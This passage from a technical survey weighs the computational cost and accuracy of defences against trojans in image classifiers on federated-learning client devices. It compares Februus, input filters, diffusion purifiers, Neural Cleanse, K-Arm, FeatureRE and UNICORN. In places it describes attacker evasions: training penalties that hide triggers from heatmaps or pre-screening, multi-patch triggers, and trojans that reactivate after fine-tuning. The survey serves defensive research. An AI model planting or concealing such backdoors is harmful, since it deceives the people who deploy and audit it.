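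For each input, Februus needs two forward passes through the classifier, one short backward pass and one run of the generator. An undefended client already makes the first forward pass, so the added work is much smaller than SentiNet's 600 passes. The device must also store the generator's parameters. Doan and colleagues do not give the generator's size or memory use, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether both networks fit on a small device.

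### Accuracy after the repair

Doan and colleagues tested Februus on four tasks against trojans that succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs. The triggers included a flower, a Post-it note and flag stickers on people's shirts.

| Task | Attack success after repair | Accuracy on clean images, undefended | Accuracy on clean images, repaired | Accuracy on triggered images, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
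| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German traffic signs | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% |
| Faces | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% |

Februus lowered accuracy on clean German signs by 1.65 percentage points and on clean Belgian signs by 1.44, although the paper's abstract claims no loss of performance. The model classified repaired signs more accurately if they had carried a trigger, probably because Februus removes the sticker from a triggered sign but removes whatever identifies a clean one, such as a digit of the speed limit. An honest user classifying 1,000 clean German signs would get about 16 additional errors, without any alarm.

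### Where the factor of 800 comes from

Februus took 6.32 ms per image on CIFAR-10, 6.49 and 8.01 ms on the two traffic-sign tasks, and 29.86 ms on faces using a VGG-16 classifier, all on an Nvidia RTX 2080, a desktop graphics card. Doan and colleagues compare the 29.86 ms with 23.3 seconds for SentiNet "for the same task" and conclude that Februus is about 800 times faster.

The 23.3 seconds in SentiNet's paper is the total for running every step in sequence. The speed advantage is about 255 times when compared with the parallel total of 7.6 seconds. Both measurements used VGG-16, but on different graphics cards and with different software.

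Much of the gap comes from the time each network pass took, not from either design. Februus completes two passes through VGG-16 within its 29.86 ms, so one pass takes less than 15 ms, compared with 2.5 seconds in the SentiNet measurements, a difference of more than a factor of 160.

The designs differ greatly in how much computation they need, though the batches of 100 hide this in the timings. SentiNet runs its check on hundreds of test images before it raises an alarm. Februus skips the check and repairs every image, so it needs only one heatmap and no search for other classes. It also does the computationally heavy learning earlier, when the generator is trained. For illustration, if one run of the generator takes as much computation as three runs of the classifier, SentiNet needs about 120 times as much computation per input as Februus. On a processor that handles images one at a time,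 nearly all of that difference would appear in the running time.

### Whether 30 milliseconds is fast enough

Doan and colleagues judge Februus fast enough for real use because self-driving systems can tolerate a delay of around 100 ms. For face recognition, Februus would exceed that limit on devices more than 3.3 times slower than the RTX 2080, including many phones and nearly all sensors.

The 100 ms limit suits the traffic-sign tasks better than the face tasks, and at 8.01 ms per sign, a device about 12 times slower would still meet it. However, the limit applies to the whole driving system, which also has to find objects, track them and plan a response. A frame may also contain several signs, each needing its own repair. The published times are averages over 100 images, but a driving system has to meet its limit on the slow ones too.

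Other applications can tolerate longer delays. Chou and colleagues consider a delay of several seconds perhaps acceptable for face recognition but impractical for driving. A phone that unlocks by face could use Februus even at a tenth of the desktop card's speed, since its owner would wait about 0.3 seconds. A camera that classifies 30 frames a second could barely run the face version even on the RTX 2080.

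### Large triggers, source-specific trojans and informed attackers

Februus has to reconstruct more of the image when the trigger is larger. On German traffic signs, accuracy began to fall once a Post-it note covered more than 14% of the image. At 25%, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but the model classified just 80.61% of the repaired images correctly. The attacker rarely controls the answer at that size but can still cause about one wrong answer in five. SentiNet was also tested with adversarial patches, which fool models that have no trojan. Semi-transparent patches covering more than 35% of the image evaded detection and still worked 90% of the time.

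Source-class-specific trojans, which defeat STRIP, also make Februus less effective. Doan and colleagues built one for a face-recognition task, with a trigger that worked on images of 50 of the 170 people. Februus reduced the trojan's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, and accuracy on the repaired images was 83.61%. The heatmap probably spreads over both the sticker and the person's features, so Februus leaves part of the trigger behind. Removing a larger region would lower the success rate further but also reduce accuracy.

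An attacker can also train the model to keep the trojan out of the heatmap. Doan and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalised heat on triggered images. A weak penalty had little effect on the defence, while a strong one reduced the model's accuracy and the trojan's success rate and lowered the model's average prediction confidence to below 20%. A malicious client could add the same term to its local training, but the server and the other clients could notice the loss of accuracy and confidence.

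The most serious doubt about Februus comes from *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do et al., 2022), which independently tested it against five attacks on four datasets. With multiple patches as triggers, the attack still succeeded on 12.63% of CIFAR-10 images and 21.02% of German traffic signs. Under the four attacks that blend, warp or vary their triggers, between 44% and 100% of triggered inputs were still classified as the target class. Februus relies on a heatmap to locate the region to cut out, which doesn't work when the trigger is spread over the whole image.

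Februus also reduced accuracy on models with no trojan, by 6 percentage points on MNIST and 42 on German signs. Doan and colleagues' procedure would reject any setting that lowered accuracy by more than two points, so the two groups must have used very different settings or generators. A client could not rely on the published accuracy without testing Februus on its own model and images.

### Filters that process the whole image

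Do and colleagues propose a filter that does not need to locate the trigger. It is a network that takes in every image and outputs a cleaned copy for the classifier. Their first version, Variational Input Filtering, squeezes the image through a compressed representation that has too little capacity for every detail. Let x be the image, x° the filtered copy and y the correct label. Training minimises

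−log p(y | x°) + λ₁‖x° − x‖ + λ₂D

where p(y | x°) is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label after filtering. The second term keeps the copy similar to the original. D measures how much information the compressed representation carries, so a larger λ₂ discards more of the image and, ideally, the trigger with it.

A second version, Adversarial Input Filtering, adds a network that generates triggers during training, which the filter learns to remove. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of all five attacks to between 1.1% and 5.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 to 5.6 percentage points. On German signs, clean accuracy hardly changed, and the highest attack success rate was 7.47%.

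At inference time, the client runs the filter and the classifier once each, without computing gradients. It can also classify the unfiltered image and flag the input if the two labels differ. This takes a second classifier pass but keeps the original answer when the labels agree. With the adversarial filter, this comparison wrongly flagged about 8% to 9% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.4% to 0.6% of clean German traffic signs. At the CIFAR-10 rate, a phone classifying 1,000 clean everyday photographs a day would raise about 80 to 90 false alarms.

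Comparing the labels before and after filtering works better against large triggers than repairing the image does. With patches of 23×23 pixels, about half the area of a CIFAR-10 image, accuracy on the filtered images was 78 percentage points lower than on clean ones, because no filter could recover what the patch had covered. The variational filter still detected all but 6.81% of these inputs through the change of label, but it wrongly flagged 14.07% of clean images.

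Most of the computation goes into training. In the main experiments, Do and colleagues trained on 70% of each dataset's test images for 600 passes. For CIFAR-10, that means 7,000 labelled images and 4.2 million training examples processed, each with a forward and a backward pass through both networks. The classifier's share alone takes about as much computation as 8 million forward passes, or more than 700,000 STRIP checks with ten copies each. The variational filter still worked with only 350 labelled images, which a single client might have, but it lost 11.27 points of clean accuracy instead of 7.67. Using fewer images did not reduce the computation, because that experiment kept the number of training steps the same.

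The filter's training objective includes the classifier's predictions, so each filter is specific to one model version. This is a difficulty in federated learning, where the model keeps changing, and Februus avoids it. A filter may still work after a small update, but a client that wants the measured protection would need a new filter for each version. It makes sense to train these filters on the server or another capable machine.

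### Diffusion models

More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image in small steps. To purify an input, the defender adds enough noise to destroy the trigger, then uses the model to restore the image. This can work on faint triggers that cover the whole image, and it requires no access to the classifier.

Every step is a full run of a large network, and *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such purifiers often need 100 to 1,000 steps. One of them, SampDetox, reduced the number of steps but still takes more than 100 and makes inference over 1,000 times slower. If an ordinary prediction takes 10 ms, the user would wait more than ten seconds. A thousandfold slowdown over about 100 steps implies that each step takes about as long as ten ordinary predictions.

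BDFirewall tries to avoid most of these steps by using separate networks for different kinds of trigger. One network locates conspicuous patches and another fills in the area they covered. A third handles patterns blended over the whole image by treating the ordinary picture as noise, reconstructing the trigger and subtracting it. For nearly invisible triggers, BDFirewall adds a little noise and removes it with a single diffusion step.

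Li and colleagues tested BDFirewall against 11 attacks and report an attack success rate 33.25% lower on average than with competing defences, and inference up to 111 times faster. If the 111-fold speedup is relative to a purifier that slows inference a thousandfold, BDFirewall still takes at least nine times as long as inference without a defence.

The client also needs memory to store four additional networks. BDFirewall was designed for people who send their images to a cloud classifier they cannot inspect. A federated client already has the classifier on its own device, so the purifier's networks must share memory with it.

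## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

STRIP, SentiNet and Februus run on every input, whereas trigger reconstruction does most of its computation once per model version. Searching for a trigger takes far more computation than checking one input, and the difference depends mainly on the number of classes, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose.

### How Neural Cleanse searches

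Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, works backwards from the formula for stamping a sticker onto an image. The defender has the model f and looks for a mask M and a pattern P that push clean images into one class. For each class t in turn, the search minimises

L(t, f((1 − M)x + MP)) + α‖M‖₁

over clean images x from the other classes. L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class t, so it is small when the stamped images land in t. ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the trigger, and α sets how heavily size counts. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1 here, because the search has to change it gradually.

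Each step stamps the current trigger onto a batch of images, runs the model, computes gradients with respect to the pixels, and adjusts M and P slightly. The search also changes α so that the trigger shrinks but keeps working.

Finding a pattern that makes a model misclassify images does not by itself prove that the model has a trojan. Gao and colleagues explain in their review that an attacker can calculate a patch that fools a clean model on most images, and they compare such patches to a "ghost" backdoor. For instance, pasting a large enough picture of a stop sign onto almost any image will make a model classify it as a stop sign. A planted trigger stands out because it works at a much smaller size than the patterns for the other classes.

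Neural Cleanse therefore compares the sizes of all the masks it has found. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, write its anomaly index as

index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × D)

where D is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The defender treats a model as trojaned if the index is above 2. Suppose a model with five classes has masks of size 20, 90, 100, 110 and 130. The median is 100, the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 10 and 30, and D is 10. The index is 80/14.8, or about 5.4, so the class with the mask of size 20 is the suspected target.

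### The number of forward passes

Let C be the number of classes, S the number of steps per class and B the number of images in a batch. Each image needs a forward and a backward pass at every step, or about three forward passes' worth of computation. The whole scan costs

C × S × B × 3 forward passes

The German traffic sign dataset has 43 classes. With 300 steps and batches of 32 images, reconstructing a trigger for one class takes the equivalent of 28,800 forward passes, counting each forward and backward pass together as three. Scanning all 43 classes takes 1,238,400. If the software skips the gradients of the model's parameters, the factor falls from three to about two, and the total falls to about 825,600.

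This scan looks for a trigger that works on images of every class. A source-class-specific trojan might respond only on stop signs, and no small pattern would then work on the other signs. To find such a trojan, the defender has to try every source class with every target class, which takes 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches and about 52 million passes. Doubling the number of classes doubles the number of passes for the first scan and roughly quadruples it for the second.

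The search also needs images to stamp. Published methods typically assume 10 to 20 clean images of each class, which a hospital or a server can collect more easily than a phone. A client with photographs of only three kinds of sign could test 3 × 42 = 126 pairs, but those tests would reveal nothing about a trojan that responds only on the other 40 kinds.

Backward passes on whole batches take a lot of memory. Smaller batches need less, but they make the gradients noisier, so the search may need more steps.

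### Measured times

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) timed Neural Cleanse on one Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Most of the models came from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In each round, teams receive over a thousand models, about half of them trojaned, and have to identify the trojaned ones.

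Neural Cleanse took 624 seconds per model in the first round and more than 30,000 in each of the next three, mostly because it had to run more searches. First-round models needed one search for each of their five classes, so a search took about 125 seconds. A second-round model with 23 classes has 506 pairs of source and target classes, and searching them all at that speed would take about 17.5 hours. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning such a model in 15 hours.

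On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Neural Cleanse took about 221,000 seconds, or 61 hours, to run one search per target class for a trigger that works on images from every class. At that rate of 221 seconds per search, trying all 999,000 pairs of source and target classes would take about seven years.

Shen and colleagues' K-Arm method finished the 61-hour task in 224 seconds on the same card. It uses the same formula for the trigger as Neural Cleanse but saves time by abandoning or postponing most of the searches.

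### How K-Arm chooses what to search

K-Arm is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which of K slot machines to play next without knowing which one pays best. Each "arm" in K-Arm is the search for a trigger for one target class or one source-target pair. Neural Cleanse completes these searches one after another, whereas K-Arm runs them in short rounds. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still sends at least 99% of the stamped images to the target class, or when it goes through the images ten times without success.

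The schedule has four steps.

1. Run two rounds for every arm as a warm-up.
2. Give each arm a score.
3. With a probability of 70%, run another round for the arm with the highest score. Otherwise, pick an arm at random.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until one trigger is smaller than a fixed threshold or the time runs out.

The score of an arm is

score = (first size − current size) / time spent + β / current size

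where the first size is that of the first trigger that worked and β is a constant, set to 100,000. (The paper prints the first difference with the opposite sign, which would favour the arms that shrink most slowly, but its explanation makes the intention clear.) Early on, triggers are large and the score mostly reflects how fast they shrink. Later the shrinking slows down, and the smallest trigger gets most of the attention.

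The random choices help the search find the attacker's target class even when its trigger isn't the smallest at first. In a sample of trojaned TrojAI models, the target class had the smallest trigger only 60% to 70% of the time after the warm-up, and about 90% of the time by the end. An older shortcut, which keeps only the classes with the smallest triggers after ten steps, often discards the right one. It classified 51% to 58% of the models correctly in rounds two to four, where guessing would get about half right.

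The warm-up still covers every arm, so a model with many classes remains slow to scan. Pre-screening removes most arms before the warm-up begins. An attacker plants a trojan by training the model on stickered images of many classes, all labelled as the target class. The model also learns to associate the ordinary content of those images with the target class, so it tends to score that class somewhat higher even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a target class only if it ranks among the top 25% of classes for at least 65% of the clean images. It keeps a pair of source and target classes only if the target ranks in the top 25% for at least 90% of the source class's images.

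Pre-screening takes one forward pass per clean image. With 20 images for each of the 43 traffic signs, that is 860 passes, and each class removed saves a search of up to 28,800 passes. On ImageNet, pre-screening reduced 1,000 target classes to 20. The scheduler alone made the scan about 12 times faster than Neural Cleanse, and pre-screening made the scan another 85 times faster.

### What the accuracy depends on

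The table gives the time per model and the share of models classified correctly. The last column adds a check in the reverse direction.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm, scheduler only | With pre-screening | With pre-screening and reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, round 1 | 624 s, 72% | 276 s, 90% | – | – |
| TrojAI, round 2 | over 30,000 s | 1,957 s, 76% | 141 s, 75% | 341 s, 89% |
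| TrojAI, round 3 | over 30,000 s | 1,740 s, 79% | 166 s, 79% | 291 s, 91% |
| TrojAI, round 4 | over 30,000 s | 1,624 s, 82% | 111 s, 80% | 204 s, 89% |
| ImageNet, trigger works on all classes | 221,000 s, 71% | 19,000 s, 88% | 224 s, 100% | – |
| ImageNet, trigger works on one source class | over 1,000,000 s | 86,000 s, 85% | 2,000 s, 85% | 4,000 s, 100% |

Pre-screening lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points on the TrojAI models. The reverse check has a larger effect, adding about 11 percentage points of accuracy and roughly doubling the time. It addresses false alarms in clean models, where some classes are so similar that a small natural feature separates them. For example, adding a dog's nose to a picture of a cat may be enough for a model to classify it as a dog, and a search mistakes this kind of small pattern for a trigger. Between classes this similar, a small pattern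 works in both directions, whereas a planted trigger usually works in only one. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and looks for pairs of classes where the pattern is much larger in one direction than in the other.

Natural features also explain why Neural Cleanse did worse than K-Arm in the first round and on ImageNet, despite completing every search. The longer a search continues on a clean class, the more likely it is to end with a small natural feature that resembles a trigger. TABOR, a 2019 variant of Neural Cleanse that adds further penalties for implausible triggers, has the same problem. In the first round it took 1,142 seconds per model, nearly twice as long as Neural Cleanse, and classified 80% of the models correctly. In the later rounds it took more than 30,000 seconds, and in round two it classified 55% correctly, little better than guessing.

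The perfect scores on ImageNet come from only 13 or 14 models each, so the TrojAI figures are a better guide. An accuracy of about 90% is less reassuring in a federation than in a competition where half of the models are trojaned. If one clean model in ten fails the check and the server releases a new version every month, clients would get about one false alarm a year even with no attacker.

K-Arm uses a fixed threshold for trigger size, which may not suit image sizes
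or kinds of model other than those it was chosen for. Shen and colleagues tuned their settings on 40 models known to be clean or trojaned, but a client has no such collection.

An attacker who knows about pre-screening can train the model with a penalty that keeps the target class's score low on clean images. In a test with ten CIFAR-10 models, a strong penalty lowered K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 40%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%, which the other clients would probably notice. A milder penalty lowered detection to 70% and accuracy to 71.4%.

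### Searches that do not go through the classes

The Scalable Trojan Scanner, which Harikumar, Le and colleagues proposed in 2020, searches for a single pattern that makes the model's predictions on different images agree, whatever the target class. The number of passes it needs therefore does not depend on the number of classes. With the same 300 steps and batches of 32, one search would take 28,800 passes for either 43 traffic signs or the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

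The saving is largest if one search is enough. But a natural feature can also make the model give many images the same prediction, so the defender may have to restart the search several times from different patterns. The search also does not apply directly to source-class-specific trojans, because images of a single class already get the same prediction without a trigger. The defender would have to add the requirement that the prediction change.

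Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) avoids the list of classes in another way. It raises the activity of individual neurons while the model processes clean images, and records which neurons push the predictions towards one class. It then searches only for triggers that activate the most suspicious neurons. In Shen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, ABS identified every trojaned model and took 4,900 seconds when the trigger worked on all classes, but it took 389,000 seconds when the trigger worked on only one source class. It was less reliable on the TrojAI models, averaging about 70% accuracy. In one of them, the neuron that carried the trojan ranked 134th, and ABS searched only for triggers that activated the top ten.

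Skipping the trigger search is faster still. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) feeds a few fixed patterns into the model and runs a trained classifier on the outputs. It took 0.1 seconds per model in the first TrojAI round, but its AUROC was only 0.59. It also requires training the classifier on hundreds of clean and trojaned models first.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

All of these searches work best on small patches. A photo filter changes the colour of every pixel, and WaNet warps the whole picture, so neither fits a small mask with a fixed pattern. Two later methods widen the search to include such triggers, but they need more computation.

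*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduces FeatureRE, which looks for the trigger's effect inside the model. FeatureRE splits the network after the last convolutional layer and searches for a set of internal features, at most 5% of the total, that send every image to the target class when fixed at certain values. It also trains a second network, a U-Net, to alter ordinary images so that they produce those feature values while staying close to the originals.

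FeatureRE runs up to 400 steps per search with batches of 128 images. By the formula above, this takes up to 153,600 passes through the classifier for each class, more than five times the 28,800 in the traffic-sign example. Every step also runs and trains the U-Net. The average scan took 531 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 8,935 seconds on a version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Both scans already used K-Arm's scheduler and ran on a machine with six workstation graphics cards.

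*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) treats each trigger as a mask and a pattern in a transformed version of the image, and searches for the mask, pattern and transformation together. One U-Net transforms the image and another converts it back. On CIFAR-10, UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. If the same ratio held for 43 traffic signs, a scan would take as much computation as about 3.3 million forward passes.

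The next table shows how much the extra computation improves detection accuracy. Each figure is the share of 20 clean and 20 trojaned CIFAR-10 models that a method classified correctly in the UNICORN experiments.

| Method | Small patch | Photo filter | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| TABOR | 92.5% | 55% | 50% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 50% | 72.5% |
| UNICORN | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

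UNICORN's wider search detects patch triggers no better than K-Arm's. When the trigger was a filter, UNICORN flagged all 20 trojaned models and K-Arm flagged none. A defender who expects printed stickers on road signs can therefore use K-Arm, which needs less computation, but an attacker who can edit the image digitally can choose a trigger that only UNICORN will find.

K-Arm's results conflict for triggers that change from image to image. Shen and colleagues report identifying all eight models with such a trojan, with no false alarms among eight clean ones. In the FeatureRE experiments, K-Arm detected only two of 20, while FeatureRE detected 19. Shen and colleagues used a stricter pre-screening setting and relied on the pre-screening scores alone, whereas the full method goes on to search for one small fixed trigger, which these trojans do not have. The FeatureRE test is larger and more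 informative about K-Arm as a client would run it.

FeatureRE assumes that a trojan's features are independent of ordinary ones. When its developers trained trojans that violated this assumption, its detection accuracy fell to 65%. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.34% to 87.36%.

### Two classes and deep networks

Neural Cleanse cannot detect any trojan in a model with only two classes. With two masks, the median lies halfway between their sizes, so each size is one median absolute deviation from the median. The anomaly index of the smaller mask is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the masks look like. Since this is below the threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse labels every such model clean. Qiu and colleagues, who give this proof, point out that the failure needs no effort from the attacker.

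Three classes are only slightly better, because the index then exceeds 2 only if the gap between the smallest and the middle mask is at least about three times the gap between the middle and the largest. Many models on client devices, such as spam filters and disease tests, have very few classes. K-Arm avoids this problem by using a fixed threshold instead of comparing classes with each other, provided that the defender can choose the threshold.

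Qiu and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse on four large image classifiers with 19 to 152 layers. They trained a clean and a trojaned version of each on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, using a simple trigger that covered 3.5% of the image. The trigger worked on more than 99% of images in every trojaned model. Neural Cleanse correctly separated the clean version from the trojaned one in only one of the eight combinations of network and dataset, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two combinations and neither in the other five. Each combination had only one pair of models, but the gap between the clean and trojaned versions' indexes also shrank as the networks got deeper. This problem affects hospitals and banks more than phones, which tend to run smaller networks.

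### Whether the cost still matters in 2026

Neural Cleanse remains a standard test for new attacks, and graphics cards have become much faster since 2021. Scanning a model with 1,000 classes takes 28.8 million passes, assuming 300 steps per class and batches of 32. A data-centre card that handles 5,000 passes a second would finish in about an hour and a half, but would need more than two months to test all pairs of classes. A server can therefore now run the simpler scan on one finished model, but an exhaustive search for source-class-specific trojans remains impractical. Scanning every client's update also requires a lot of computation, which DeTrigger tries to reduce.

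Recent attacks suggest that more computation would not always help. In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted a trojan in a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, by editing its parameters directly. The trojan responds only when at least two of three small patches appear together. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, Neural Cleanse's masks spread over the whole image. When the researchers limited the mask to 2% of the image to make the search easier, Neural Cleanse identified the target class as "pencil sharpener" instead of "goldfish", and its reconstructed trigger worked on only 0.03% of images. The search fails on triggers made of several parts because one part alone has almost no effect, so the gradients provide little guidance.

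A trojan can also stay dormant until after the scan. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted trojans in pretrained image models and then trained the models to ignore the trigger. When a victim later fine-tuned the model on clean data, the trojan became active again. In one experiment, the attacker prepared the trojan with one collection of aerial photographs and the victim fine-tuned on another. The trigger then changed the prediction to "parking lot" for 87.46% of images that showed something else. Of the seven defences the researchers tested, only one could detect and repair the trojan, and it worked only on the family of models it was designed for. The other six, including Neural Cleanse, did not reliably remove the threat.

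The experiments did not involve a federation, but many federations could start from a downloaded model and let each client adapt the resulting model to its own data. A scan at the server would then miss a trojan that appears only after the adaptation. Each client would have to scan its own adapted copy, so the search would run once per client instead of once per model version.

### Checking inputs with the recovered trigger

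Once a search has found a trigger, the client can check inputs with very little computation. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the mask and pattern together contain 4,096 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes at one byte each. The client also knows the suspected target class, so it can skip every input that the model assigns to another class. If 43 classes of traffic sign were equally common, only one clean input in 43 would need checking.

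The simplest check is to compare the pixels under the mask with the recovered pattern, but it can fail. As Wang and colleagues note in the UNICORN paper, a reconstructed trigger often differs from the original and still activates the trojan. The model's internal features are a better basis for comparison, because both versions of the trigger should affect them similarly. To prepare the check, the client can stamp the recovered trigger onto 100 clean images and record the model's features for the stamped and unstamped versions, which takes 200 forward passes per model version. Ordinary prediction already computes the features of each new input, so the check adds only a comparison between lists of numbers.

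Li, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis developed a detector of this general kind in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021). It uses a reconstructed trigger to recognise trojaned inputs as they arrive, and also infers the image's original class. Knowing that class would let a car treat a stickered stop sign as a stop sign without repairing the image, whereas Februus has to repair it.

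Restricting the check to one class also keeps false alarms rare. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the clean inputs it examined, the overall false rejection rate with 43 equally common classes would be about 0.12%. Errors in the search are harder to limit. If the search misses the trojan, the client has no trigger to compare inputs with and accepts every trojaned input. If it mistakes a natural feature for a trigger, the client may keep rejecting genuine images of a class that no trojan targets. STRIP's errors do not depend on an earlier judgment about whether the model is trojaned.

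The client can also use the result to disable the trojan. FeatureRE reverses the sign of the internal features it has linked to the trigger, which takes almost no computation during a prediction. In tests on three datasets, this lowered the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 percentage points on German traffic signs and by less than 0.2 points on the other two datasets. Wang and colleagues needed only ten clean images per class.

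The repair lasts only until the next model version, because the shared model on the server still contains the trojan. The recovered trigger may remain useful for longer, since the attacker's sticker does not change when the server averages in new updates. A client could start the next search from the old mask and pattern and test the old target class first, which would take 28,800 passes or fewer instead of 1,238,400. It would still need an occasional full search to find trojans added by other attackers. FLIP, a defence designed for federated learning, has clients reconstruct triggers during training to make the shared model itself less responsive to them.

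## What a client device can afford

A trigger search takes over a million forward passes for a model with 43 classes, while STRIP with ten copies adds ten forward passes to every prediction. Whether a client can run either depends on its speed, its memory, its battery, how many passes it can run at once and whether the work can be delayed.

### A hundred milliseconds per frame

If a device takes 30 ms for a forward pass and has 100 ms for each camera frame, it can run three passes per frame, one for the ordinary prediction and two for a detector. STRIP needs a total of eleven passes, which would take 330 ms if run one after another, so the device would process about three frames a second instead of ten. SCALE-UP would take 180 ms and SentiNet about 18 seconds. Februus comes closest to fitting because it runs the classifier only twice, but its heatmap and generator would have to run in the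 remaining 40 ms.

The assumed 30 ms is realistic. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports about 29 ms per image for a fruit-detection network running in PyTorch, a common program for training models, on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small Nvidia board with its own graphics processor. With TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running finished models, and numbers stored in 16 bits instead of 32, the same network took about 6.2 ms. At that speed, eleven passes would take about 68 ms and fit within the time for one frame. Whether a client can run STRIP in time can therefore depend on its software as much as on its processor.

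Those 68 ms cover only the network. The energy figures in the same paper imply that a complete prediction took about 14 ms, including steps such as preparing the image. Eleven predictions would therefore take about 150 ms if the device repeated those steps for every copy. It should instead prepare the image once, before blending to make the copies.

Delay is hard to predict from the number of arithmetic operations a network needs. In *Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* (2026), on a Jetson Orin Nano, a ResNet took 3.6 ms and a MobileViT-XXS took 2.6 ms, although the ResNet needs fewer operations. A trojan detector therefore has to be timed on the actual client device.

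Researchers have rarely timed trojan detectors on client hardware. CLEANN, which was built for embedded hardware, is one of the few exceptions. The published times for STRIP, SCALE-UP, Februus and K-Arm all come from data-centre, desktop or workstation graphics cards. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) compares the running times of four other detectors and concludes that they suit devices with a lot of computing power or tasks with few inputs. The slowest tests each input on many slightly altered versions of the model. A check that used only the features of the last hidden layer was fast on simple networks, because an ordinary prediction computes those features anyway. These times leave out all preparation, such as training a classifier for the detector.

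### Running the copies together

The 330 ms figure leaves out any time saved by processing several copies at once, and the Jetson would probably save some. With 32-bit numbers in both programs, TensorRT ran the network in 12.1 ms and PyTorch took 29 ms, so more than half of PyTorch's time was avoidable. A batch of eleven copies could share at least part of that overhead.

Many phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip designed to run neural networks. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) compares NPUs with phones' CPUs and GPUs for running language models. The NPU was usually the fastest at reading a prompt, where it can process many tokens in parallel, if its software was mature. When the model wrote its reply one token at a time, the NPU could use two to four times as much energy as the alternatives.

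The NPU can process STRIP's altered images together, as it does the tokens of a prompt, because all the images are available at the start. A detector that compares generated replies would benefit less, because the model still generates each reply one token per pass.

### Energy and heat

With TensorRT and 16-bit numbers, the fruit-detection network used about 0.084 joules per image above the Jetson's idle consumption. If a phone used the same amount, a check with ten extra passes would take 0.84 joules. Checking 1,000 photographs a day would use about 1.2% of a 19 watt-hour (68,400-joule) battery. A camera app that checked one frame every second would empty that battery in about 23 hours through the checks alone.

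Language models need far more energy. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports that models with up to about two billion parameters use an average of 40 to 212 joules per inference on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. Answering 20 altered prompts one after another to check a single question would use roughly 800 to 4,200 joules, or 1% to 6% of the phone battery.

A slower setting doesn't necessarily save energy. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a system that measures cucumbers from camera images. On a Jetson Orin Nano in 15-watt mode, the system measured 44 cucumbers in a total of 183 seconds, using 42 joules per cucumber. In 7-watt mode, it took 446 seconds and used 73 joules per cucumber, because the job lasted longer and the board consumes power even while it waits. A detector likewise adds to energy use by keeping a device awake when it would otherwise go back to sleep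 after each prediction.

Shrinking the model frees up some energy but makes the model less accurate. In the cucumber tests, storing most of the model's numbers in 8 bits cut energy use on a Raspberry Pi 4 by a quarter, but the average error in length rose from 0.82 to 1.12 cm.

Sustained work also heats the processor, and a hot phone slows down to prevent damage. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model write the same long essay 20 times on each of several devices.

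| Device | Memory | Power, idle to maximum | Speed under sustained load |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 0.6 to 10 W | About 40% lower within three essays |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12 GB | 0.8 to 12 W | About 15% lower after 20 essays |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H accelerator | 8 GB | 3.5 to 12 W | Unchanged |

At 60% of its normal speed, the device in the illustration would need 50 ms per pass and 550 ms for STRIP. Checking occasional photographs wouldn't heat a phone enough to slow it this much, but checking continuous video might. Boards have more room to cool. In the cucumber tests, a Raspberry Pi 4 without a fan reached 53 °C after half an hour of constant work, 27 degrees below the temperature at which it slows down.

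The accelerator's energy use is less certain than its speed. Tummalapalli and colleagues had no sensor on the accelerator's power supply, and the average of 1.87 watts they report during the test is below their own idle figure for the same equipment. Their result of 270 millijoules per token is also well below the 425 or more that *Seeing at the Edge* reports for the Raspberry Pi 5 with models of similar size.

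*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that slowing down can increase total energy use because the job takes longer. It suggests that assistants on phones switch to a smaller model when the phone gets hot. A detector could also use fewer copies when the phone is hot, but an attacker could then face a weaker check by waiting for the phone to heat up or by keeping it busy.

### Memory on a microcontroller

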